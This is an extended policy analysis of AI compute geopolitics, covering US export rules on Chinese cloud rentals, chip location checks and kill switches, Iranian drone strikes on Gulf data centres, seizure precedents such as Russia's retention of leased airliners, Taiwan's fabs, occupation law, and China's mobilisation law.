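Operators that rely on Chinese tenants have the most reason to resist. DayOne, a Singapore data centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. Losing that customer might be as bad for such a company as losing its chips, and its lenders would have to worry about both risks.

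### How far the balance would shift

If a rival loses a fraction *f* of its usable compute and the other side's compute stays the same, the ratio between them is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Suppose one country has six times its rival's compute. If the rival loses a third of its compute, the ratio rises by half, from 6:1 to 9:1, because six divided by two thirds is nine.

| Share of usable compute lost | Effect on the ratio |
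|---|---|
| 23% (estimated Chinese rentals in 2026) | Rises by 30% |
| 32% (projected for 2027) | Rises by 47% |
| One third | Rises by 50% |
| One half | Doubles |

The seven-to-one American lead given earlier counts only chips inside China as Chinese compute. Those chips came to about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they were 77% of the compute Chinese companies could use, the companies rented about 600,000 H100e more abroad, and the American lead was about 5.4 to 1. Losing all the rentals would return it to 7 to 1. These figures are rough because the 77% is an estimate for 2026, while the chip count is from the end of 2025.

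Losing 23% of its compute would set China back about three months if its compute grows 2.6-fold a year, according to the lead-time formula used for pooled American compute. But that is a national average, and a lab that does most of its training abroad would fall much further behind than one with its own chips in China. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity.

Chinese chips could replace the rented ones only slowly. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below an H100, so China would need two to four of them to replace each H100 it lost. Their makers compete with phone and car companies for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. The rule may worsen this shortage, because it also tightens checks on Chinese-designed chips at foreign factories.

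### What Moonshot and Z.ai expect

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the time between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027.

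If a lab's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, losing half of it would be expected to cause a six-month delay. A loss of that size seems plausible for Moonshot, given how important overseas chips were to Kimi K3. If the gap between major models stayed at a year, Moonshot would release two in two years instead of four, which is a larger loss than a single delay. That could happen if the lab lost the growth in overseas capacity as well as the existing machines. The forecast comes from insiders and depends on a complete cut-off, so it is better read as a bad case for Moonshot than as the likely outcome.

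Z.ai, another Chinese lab, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. It will be hard to tell how much of any such gap, or of delays to later releases, is due to the rule and how much is due to better protection against distillation.

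### Who gets the freed capacity

Owners of the freed machines can rent them to any customer that isn't Chinese, and the rule doesn't direct them to American labs. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York exchange for AI computing capacity, said Asian data centres with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jain said they were also looking for customers in Western Europe, but would not name any buyers or sellers.

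Rental prices suggest that the extra supply is real but small. Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, a fall of 7% that still left the price 58% higher than a year earlier. In Shenzhen, a B300 server was selling for up to $3.4 million on the grey market. If the server held the usual eight chips, that price would cover almost seven years of renting them at the rate outside China. A gap that wide suggests that Chinese buyers find it very hard to get the same computing power any other way.

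American labs are natural customers because they are short of compute, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. But they might not want to put their best models in a data center whose owner has close ties to China. They could use the compute there for less sensitive work, or leave it to European companies.

American companies have a clearer advantage in new chips. A Malaysian firm with Chinese tenants now needs a licence to receive Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company building in Malaysia does not. The rule therefore steers future chip supply in Southeast Asia towards American owners.

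Who rents the freed machines hardly matters for the race between countries. If American companies took all 600,000 H100e, their lead over China would rise from 7 to 1 to about 7.3 to 1. At the end of 2025, the American stock was growing by that amount roughly every two weeks. Who rents the machines could matter for the race between American labs, because 600,000 H100e is twice the size of Colossus 1 and would be a large addition to any one lab.

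### Tightening the rule in a war

In principle, Washington could tighten the rule within days. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15, and it took effect four days later. Officials are accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first and from most court review. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule and had BIS issue it, so the White House can evidently direct the process.

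In a war, the president could cancel the 90-day period, lower the threshold to zero and refuse every licence. Data centre operators can lock out a customer in minutes, which would deny China compute faster than any seizure of buildings or machines could. American-owned sites would probably lock out Chinese customers immediately.

With other operators, the president would be relying on the threat that a disobedient data centre will get no more American chips. That threat might lose force in a war over Taiwan, which could stop production of most advanced chips. A company that expected no deliveries anyway would have less to lose by keeping its Chinese tenants. The United States could still threaten the company's access to banks, or press the host government to act.

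The rule may also leave the United States with less compute to deny China in any war. If Chinese companies have given up their rentals by the spring of 2027, Washington will have already used this power in peacetime, and China will have had time to adapt. But the United States might relax the rule in trade talks with Beijing, since their truce expires on January 10. That would restore the rentals and the threat to cut them off.

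### Chips that report their location or switch off

Some lawmakers want to use features of the chips themselves to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. As introduced, it would also have the Commerce Department study further security features, but would not require companies to install a remote off switch. Such a requirement could be added to the annual defence bill. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reported that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to that bill.

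The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The method gives only a maximum distance, so a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection.

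This would help against smuggling, which supplies perhaps a third of the compute inside China. It would not affect rentals, because a chip in Johor would pass the test no matter who was using it.

Remote disabling could work against both. The maker could send a command to shut a chip down, or design it to stop unless someone regularly renewed a digital licence. In a crisis, a government that controlled the licences could cut off compute without the help of the data centre or its host country. This would work only on chips built with the feature, so it would not affect the millions already in use.

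Nvidia strongly objects to kill switches and backdoors. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia is less opposed to checking location, and later that year it developed optional software that lets customers locate their own chips.

China objects to American control of the switch. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and shutdown risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A compulsory switch would confirm Beijing's suspicion and give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Customers in friendly countries might also worry, since Washington could use the same switch in a dispute with them.

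Security researchers have argued against built-in government access since the 1990s. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials listen in. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the access system, and the government eventually dropped the plan. A flaw in an off switch for AI chips would be more dangerous. If an enemy obtained the keys during a war, it could shut down American data centres, which have far more of these chips than Chinese ones. A location check carries much less of this risk, because someone who stole its keys could lie about where chips were but could not turn them off.

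## Hardware on foreign soil in the Gulf, Russia and Taiwan

American export rules affect a data centre abroad mainly through its future chip supplies. An enemy with drones can attack the machines directly, and the host government can keep them. Iran put several Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of action in March 2026. The nearest precedent for a host state keeping foreign machines is from 2022, when Russia kept more than 400 leased airliners. A war over Taiwan would bring both risks and could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

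### The strikes of March 1, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting.

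AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another if one fails. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, notes that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. That spacing protects a region against a fire or a local power cut, but not against an air campaign. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which standard backup plans did not allow for, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

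Some customers' services were working again within days. The ride-hailing company Careem said its services were fully operational by March 3, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The news publisher EnterpriseAM reported that other services were coming back as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website to another region and restored missing data by hand from its local systems. The bank ADCB's app and contact centre were still down that same morning.

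Repairing the buildings took much longer. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). It had also stopped billing customers in both regions (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026).

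On September 15, AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "working on replacing the affected infrastructure".

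These buildings served banks, delivery apps and office software, and there seems to be no public count of the AI chips in them. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, but *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. The strikes show how vulnerable data centres are, but they probably had little effect on the AI race.

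### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military". RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings, because cloud companies do not publish their customer lists and can move work between sites. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest.

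The threats broadened on March 31, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. They promised to destroy one facility for every assassination in Iran, according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). On April 3, one of their generals, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion site under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. Iran threatened to strike the site if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

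Stargate UAE would matter far more to the AI race than the buildings Iran hit in March. The site is due to have 1 gigawatt of capacity, the first 200 megawatts of which were due in 2026. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, 1 gigawatt would support about 900,000 H100e, half of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Newer chips would provide more H100e for the same power. The site's location was not public until Iran's video showed a map, which two people familiar with the project told Reuters was accurate (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

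### Whether the strikes changed the Gulf's plans

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran's strikes were meant to frighten investors but failed, because the Gulf's attractions are the same as before the war. Soliman cites governments that can commit money for decades, cheap energy, and closeness to users in South Asia, whom Gulf data centres can reach in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Soliman adds that Brookfield, a large investor, confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar.

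Events since May mostly support this. Work on the Emirati campus continued, and the Saudi company Humain still planned to build more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The Emirates originally planned to put 5 gigawatts on one campus of 10 square miles. Reuters' sources now expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the rest to be spread across the country, with air defences and perhaps some underground buildings. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites a bunker developer who says building underground costs twice as much per square foot as usual and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. Spreading out the chips makes them less useful for a single giant training run, as SpaceX found in Memphis. The strikes did not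 stop the programme, but they may have made it slower and less suited to training.

Soliman considers air defence feasible. By May 6, Iran had fired 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit something, so about 95% failed. But an attacker could still hit a single large building by sending enough drones at it. If each drone has a 5% chance of hitting, independently of the others, an attacker needs 14 for an even chance of at least one hit and 45 for a 90% chance. Analysts usually estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, so 45 would cost at most about $2.3 million, compared with $12.9 billion for Colossus 1. One hit might shut down part of a site that size for months, though it would not destroy it.

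### Why destruction is easier than capture

An attacker can disable a data centre without reaching the chips, because the site needs constant cooling and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

To use the chips, an attacker would have to take the site with its power, cooling and network connections intact, then find people who could run it and get past the owner's software controls. AWS owned its Gulf buildings, knew how they worked and could order parts, yet after six months it had not fully restored them. An invading army would probably capture a damaged site and know much less about it. Iran also had no realistic way to occupy Abu Dhabi.

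Destroying the machines therefore suits a country that wants to reduce a rival's lead and does not expect to capture them. A host government can capture them much more easily because its police can enter the building without a fight, the local grid supplies the power, and many of the technicians live nearby. The owner's best response would be to cut off software, parts and replacements.

### How Russia kept the airliners

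Western governments tried that kind of cut-off against Russian airlines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia and gave leasing companies until March 28 to end their contracts. The companies demanded their planes back. Russia banned aircraft exports on March 10 and a few days later passed a law letting airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register. More than 400 of these planes, worth roughly $10 billion, were stuck in Russia.

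Very few of the planes left Russia. In June 2025 the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) wrote that most of the 147 aircraft in the main English court case were still there and carrying passengers. The law firm McGuireWoods gives a similar account. Airlines kept them flying with parts taken from grounded planes or bought through third countries. Reuters found in 2023 that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in just over a year.

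The newest aircraft were the hardest to keep flying. In October 2024, Russian newspapers reported that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, mostly because their engines needed overhauls that the maker's service network would not provide. Older models were easier to maintain because more mechanics knew them and more second-hand parts were available.

### What the aircraft's owners recovered

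The owners got most of their money from insurance, and only after a long delay. Each lessor in the English case had one policy that covered war risks and another that covered everything else, and the insurers disagreed about who had caused the loss. The ordinary insurers would have to pay if the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the planes, and the war-risk insurers would have to pay if the Russian government had forced the loss. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court held that the owners lost their aircraft on March 10, 2022, because of Russia's export ban, and that the war-risk insurers were liable. The equipment had an insured value of over $4.5 billion.

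AerCap, the largest lessor, was entitled to about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). It had hoped for more under its other policy. In September 2025, the judge refused the insurers permission to appeal (Claims Journal's *Insurers Lose Bid to Appeal London Judgment Over Jets Lost in Russia* (2025)). In 2023, AerCap had also accepted about $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and some engines that Aeroflot's group was using.

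In May 2026 an English court rejected attempts by two insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, to recover around $340 million (Corry 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). The two had paid AerCap $57.6 million and $240 million. The lessors are also claiming on the Russian airlines' policies. The law firm Stewarts says these policies let an owner claim directly from the Western reinsurers, which had agreed to cover the Russian insurers' losses. The reinsurers argue that Russian law does not allow such claims (Law360, *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*).

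An American company that lost chips to a host government would need insurance beyond an ordinary property policy, which usually excludes war. It would also need to show that the government had caused the loss, which would be easier with a published decree like Russia's export ban. Even then it might wait years, as the lessors did, whose main judgment came 39 months after the loss. In that time, a company without its chips could miss several generations of AI models.

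### How long a host state could use the chips

A 200-megawatt site could support about 180,000 H100 equivalents. If a host government kept an American-owned site of that size, the Nvidia chips there would continue to work with the software already installed, unless Nvidia had built in a way to disable them remotely. Local engineers could immediately run published models on them.

The cloud company's software would be a bigger problem. In an AWS data centre, Amazon's systems check who each customer is, assign machines to them and manage encryption keys. If Amazon cut the site off, the new operator would probably have to erase the servers and set them up again. This would be easiest with Nvidia hardware, because so many engineers outside Nvidia know how to use it. Amazon's Trainium chips depend more on Amazon's tools. With either chip, the operator would stop getting security fixes, and hackers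 could exploit a growing number of known flaws.

Chips also break. In 2024, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 220 of them from faults in the chips or their memory. If all those faults had been permanent, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. The true rate is probably lower, because restarting a chip often clears a fault. An operator without a supplier could move work to the remaining machines and strip the broken ones for parts. It could probably buy fans, pumps and power supplies from other makers.

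The site would fall behind its competitors much faster than its hardware would fail. The table applies the 9% failure rate to the site and compares the result with a site that started at the same size and grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI compute has.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Compute relative to the growing site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 35% |
| 2 | 83% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |

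The main difference from the aircraft is that chips become outdated faster. A ten-year-old Boeing carries as many passengers as it did when it was new, so Russian airlines mostly had to worry about maintenance. They also risked crashes, whereas a data centre can safely run a chip until it fails. A host state could probably use seized chips to answer users or analyse intelligence for four or five years. It could compete with frontier labs for perhaps one or two years, and only if it had seized enough chips to begin with.

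The last column of the table assumes that everyone else can still buy chips. A war over Taiwan might put an end to that.

### Disabling Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main processors in nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's, mostly at factories in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, each about the size of a bus, that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits.

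Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely if China invaded. According to its unnamed sources, American officials had brought up the risk with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines off. The Dutch had also run simulations of an invasion. It is not publicly known who would give the order, whether engineers could reverse the shutdown, or whether the command would get through if an attack had already cut Taiwan's undersea cables.

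Officials have publicly disagreed about destroying Taiwan's chip factories to keep them from China. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, responded to similar talk by saying that Taiwan's forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the factories. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that destroying the factories was unnecessary because China could not run them without foreign equipment.

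### Why a captured factory would not give China its output

Chen's argument is strong, at least for the first few years. An advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps to make. TSMC relies on chemicals from Japan, machines and spare parts from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and continual help from suppliers' engineers. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the factories depend on real-time connections to the outside world. Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but those countries probably would stop serving a factory under Chinese control.

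A working factory would still not produce complete AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and a packaging plant has to join the memory to the processor. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade or damage to its ports could leave the factories short of electricity. A power failure alone can ruin wafers partway through production.

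China might gain something from seizing TSMC's fabs, since the masks, which carry the patterns for existing chip designs, would still be there and warehouses might hold finished chips. Chinese engineers could study the machines, and some of TSMC's staff might cooperate or have no choice. These would help China's chip industry over several years, but during the war China could probably count only on whatever finished chips it found. Nexperia had a similar problem on a small scale, since its European factories relied on the Guangdong plant to finish their chips.

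### What installed chips would then be worth

If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, chips already in data centres would lose value much more slowly. A fixed set of chips normally loses more than half its share of the world's compute within a year, but its share would hardly change if nobody could add new chips. A government that seized a large data centre at the start of the war could therefore keep its advantage for years rather than months.

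Prices would rise for the same reason. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the rent for a given chip falls by about 23% a year. Take a chip with four years left, and set its first year's rent at 1:

1 + 0.77 + 0.59 + 0.46 = 2.82

If the shortage held rents steady, the total would be 4, so the chip would be worth 42% more. If rents doubled, it would be worth nearly three times as much. A doubling does not seem extreme, since rents rose by about 30% during the shortage of early 2026 even though new chips were still arriving in record numbers. Compensation follows market rent, so the government would also owe owners more for each month it kept their machines.

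Production outside Taiwan would partly offset the loss of Taiwanese chips. TSMC's Arizona factory began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, though at first they had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories elsewhere, but customers would need a year or more to redesign their chips for those factories.

The loss might also narrow the American lead, because China makes some AI chips of its own. Suppose the United States stayed at its end-of-2025 total of 14 million H100e while China added 1 million a year to its 2 million. The ratio would fall from 7:1 to 4.7:1 after one year and 3.5:1 after two. This is only an illustration, because China's factories also need imported equipment and memory. But it suggests that the country with the larger stock would gain less from a halt in production than it might expect, and would have more reason to pool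 the compute it already had.

### Whether an occupier may take private servers

The Hague Regulations of 1907 contain the main rules on property under occupation, and they apply only when a hostile army actually controls territory. They would not cover a Gulf state that kept American chips on its own soil, or Russia's treatment of the airliners, where contracts, local law and investment treaties matter more. They also do not govern strikes like Iran's. RUSI explains that a data centre with both civilian and military users can be a lawful target, but only if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. If China took Taiwan, it would probably deny being an occupier, because it regards the island as its own territory.

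Article 46 sets the general rule that "private property cannot be confiscated". Article 52 allows requisitions, but only for the needs of the army of occupation and in proportion to the country's resources. The army must pay in cash or give a receipt and pay as soon as possible. An occupying army could therefore lawfully requisition computing time to plan its supply convoys, but not a data centre to train a commercial model for companies at home.

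An occupier would most want to use the exception in Article 53, which lets an army seize certain things "even if they belong to private individuals", including equipment for transmitting news, means of transport and "all kinds of munitions of war". The army must return them and settle compensation when peace is made.

Routers, fibre links and telephone exchanges fit the wording about transmitting news. AI servers fit it badly because they mainly calculate and only pass on messages as a side effect. A data centre that runs a messaging service would fit better than one that trains models. If an internet connection were enough to make a whole building communications equipment, the exception would cover almost every modern office.

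An occupier could argue instead that the servers are munitions of war. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare gives this argument some support, because it extends the category to private property with a direct military use. The argument would be reasonable for a server that was already analysing drone footage, but much harder to make for one that had only recommended films, even though it could start analysing drone footage the next day.

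The best precedent against a broad reading is a 1956 ruling on oil by Singapore's Court of Appeal. Japan had seized privately owned oilfields in Sumatra in 1942 and shipped the oil to Singapore, where British forces captured what was left in 1945 and treated it as spoils of war. The court ruled that the oil still belonged to the companies. It held that crude oil in the ground was not a munition of war, because it had to be extracted and refined before an army could use it. It also found that Japan had taken the oil to supply its whole war effort and its civilians, well beyond what the occupying army needed.

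The first part of that ruling helps server owners less than it helped the oil companies, because servers are ready to use. The second part helps them more, because an occupier that wanted compute for the AI race would be taking it to benefit its own economy. The owner of a chip factory has a stronger claim than the owner of a data centre on both points, because the factory is a fixed plant that makes components and an occupier would want most of its output for use at home.

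These rules would probably not stop a government that thought the chips could decide a war. They might still matter to the banks, insurers and suppliers that dealt with that government afterwards, and to owners seeking compensation. Those owners could wait years, as the oil companies won their case 14 years after Japan took the fields.

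## How China could respond to a seizure

China could respond to an American seizure or merger by putting its own companies' compute under state direction, taking foreign companies' property, withholding supplies that American companies need, or sabotaging the data centres of a project that seemed about to win. The Chinese state already has broad legal authority over machines inside the country.

### What Chinese law lets the state take

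China adopted its National Defense Mobilization Law in February 2010 and revised it on August 28, 2026, effective October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes the new definition of mobilisation, which includes measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities".

Under the draft revision of April 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on mobilisation and the president proclaims it. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start mobilising before the committee decides. The adopted law has two more articles than the draft, so some details may differ.

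The Library of Congress (2010) described the original law as covering threats to sovereignty and security, and the revised law also covers threats to "development interests". Beijing might now invoke the law short of war, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026). If the United States cut Chinese companies off from all the compute they rent abroad, Beijing could plausibly call that a threat to its development interests.

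Once mobilisation begins, the draft lets county governments and higher authorities requisition civilian resources if state reserves fall short. These resources include any facilities, equipment and premises that organisations own or use for production or services. A data centre fits this definition much better than it fits the American plant-seizure laws, which cover "articles or materials". The definition also covers chips that a lab rents, because it includes equipment that organisations use but don't own. The draft exempts household necessities and the essentials of places such as kindergartens and care homes, but not data centres.

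This power has some limits. The armed forces or militia must first request the property, so an order to give Alibaba's chips to a competitor for a commercial chatbot would not obviously qualify. The government must register what it takes, issue a receipt and return the property after use. It must also pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses, the standard also used in the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). A company could claim compensation for broken chips, but probably not for losing its lead over competitors.

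A company would have trouble enforcing these limits because, as Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out, Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. The government can fine a company that refuses a requisition and force it to comply.

The adopted law may also let the state take ownership of property. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the law replaced the power to requisition property with a power to "expropriate" it, but China Daily lists both powers. The April draft allowed only requisition, so legislators probably added expropriation during the summer. An American president has no equivalent general power.

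Beijing might not need to seize any compute. The draft National Defense Mobilization Law requires companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military production to put that work first, much like an American priority order. It also allows the state to control electricity and information networks. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), the adopted law requires special measures like these to be necessary, reasonable and timely.

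The draft does not mention computing power by name. The closest official language is a new provision on using advanced technology and building mobilisation capabilities in "emerging fields". Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the law makes even a commercial model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 an asset the state can mobilise. Hoffman cites a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which said that civilian technology and infrastructure could be integrated directly into the combat system. The article is general military theory rather than a plan for AI chips, but the law's wording would not exclude them.

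### What the national computing network can direct

Officials need to know where chips are to requisition them quickly, and China's officials know where most of the country's chips are. A platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitors 1.37 million petaflops of AI compute, about 72% of the national total (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do in a 16-bit format. If the Chinese figure also uses 16-bit operations, the national total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's data imply for the end of 2025.

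Monitoring a chip does not give the platform control over it. The platform is still a test system, and the laboratory's Deng Qing describes its monitoring as the "eyes" of the network. Any one operator can assign users a much smaller share of the country's computing power than the platform monitors. The state-owned carrier China Mobile said in 2025 that it could dispatch a sixth of the country's computing resources, according to the trade site Laoyaoba, and that figure seems to include ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

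The network mostly sends customers' jobs to machines with spare capacity. Schaefer, in *Forum*, a Stanford collection on China's latest five-year plan, attributes this policy to American export controls, which have pushed China to get more work out of the hardware it has. In the Chinese newspaper feature *织就算力一张网* (2026), an executive at a company that runs a hub in Zhengzhou claims that scheduling raised the use of the network's machines from under 50% to full capacity. That would double the work done by the same chips. But this is a supplier's claim about its own product, and chips in full use are not necessarily doing important work.

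China Mobile's network links Wuhan to the eight national computing hubs with a delay of 10 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters for a job that runs at one site, but it would slow every update of a training run split between hubs. The sites also contain different chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies the mismatch between Nvidia's and Huawei's software as a main obstacle.

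Beijing can direct the state carriers' data centres fairly easily, but it would probably need a new order to redirect the private clusters where companies such as Alibaba and Tencent develop their models. There seems to be no public count of how China's AI chips are divided among companies, but the carriers' share may grow. Bloomberg News' *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with state companies running most of them and Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology. The government wants to connect the country's scattered sites by 2028, but it is unclear how the private companies' sites would fit in.

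### Whether China could pool its compute faster

China could probably decide to pool its compute faster than the United States could, because its government faces less resistance. The cabinet and the military commission could order a requisition in a day, and no Chinese court is likely to suspend it. An American president could redirect computing time almost as quickly under the Defense Production Act, but a full merger would need the companies' consent or a new law.

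China would probably need longer for the engineering, because its chips are more varied and spread over smaller sites. Beijing also cannot requisition the machines Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's drone industry is a useful comparison. It has about 70% of the world's production capacity, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that it could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, mostly because civilian companies are hard to mobilise for military work. Domino Theory reports that the Beijing think tank Dong Fang Hong described resources the state cannot quickly identify, organise and allocate as "just potential resources". The monitoring platform helps identify AI chips, but organising them is still mostly untested.

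China could avoid much of this work by leaving existing chips where they are and sending new ones to a single project, as it does in *AI 2027*. If the national stock grows by a factor of *g* in a year and the project gets a share *s* of the new chips, the project's share of the total after a year is

*s* × (*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

If a Chinese national project received 80% of new chips and China's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, the project would have 49% of the country's compute at the end of that year. If export controls held growth to 1.5-fold, it would have 27%. The United States could also use priority orders to direct new chips to a national project, and its chip supply is much larger. China would probably announce a national project first, but it might not have a working one any sooner than the United States.

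### Retaliation against companies and supply chains

Pooling would not give China more chips, so Beijing might also try to slow American companies. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, called the revised mobilisation law "a blank check" and warned that the state could requisition or expropriate foreign-owned companies in China. The state-backed *Global Times* dismissed criticism of the law as hype about a "China threat".

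Taking foreign companies' property would probably give China little AI compute, because American cloud companies keep most of their chips elsewhere. The purpose would be to do economic damage. A car company that lost its Chinese factory would press Washington to settle, even though the loss had no direct effect on American AI. Seizures would also make foreign investors more reluctant to invest in China, so threatening them would serve Beijing better than carrying them out. If Washington took Chinese-owned property in the United States, Beijing could present its own seizures as a response in kind, but it would have a weaker excuse if Washington had only moved compute between American labs.

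China could do more damage to the American AI industry by withholding materials and parts, as it did when it blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths and began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025. Gallium is used in some of the lasers that send data between servers, and rare-earth magnets are used in chipmaking machines and cooling equipment. Chinese companies also make many of the optical modules that connect AI chips.

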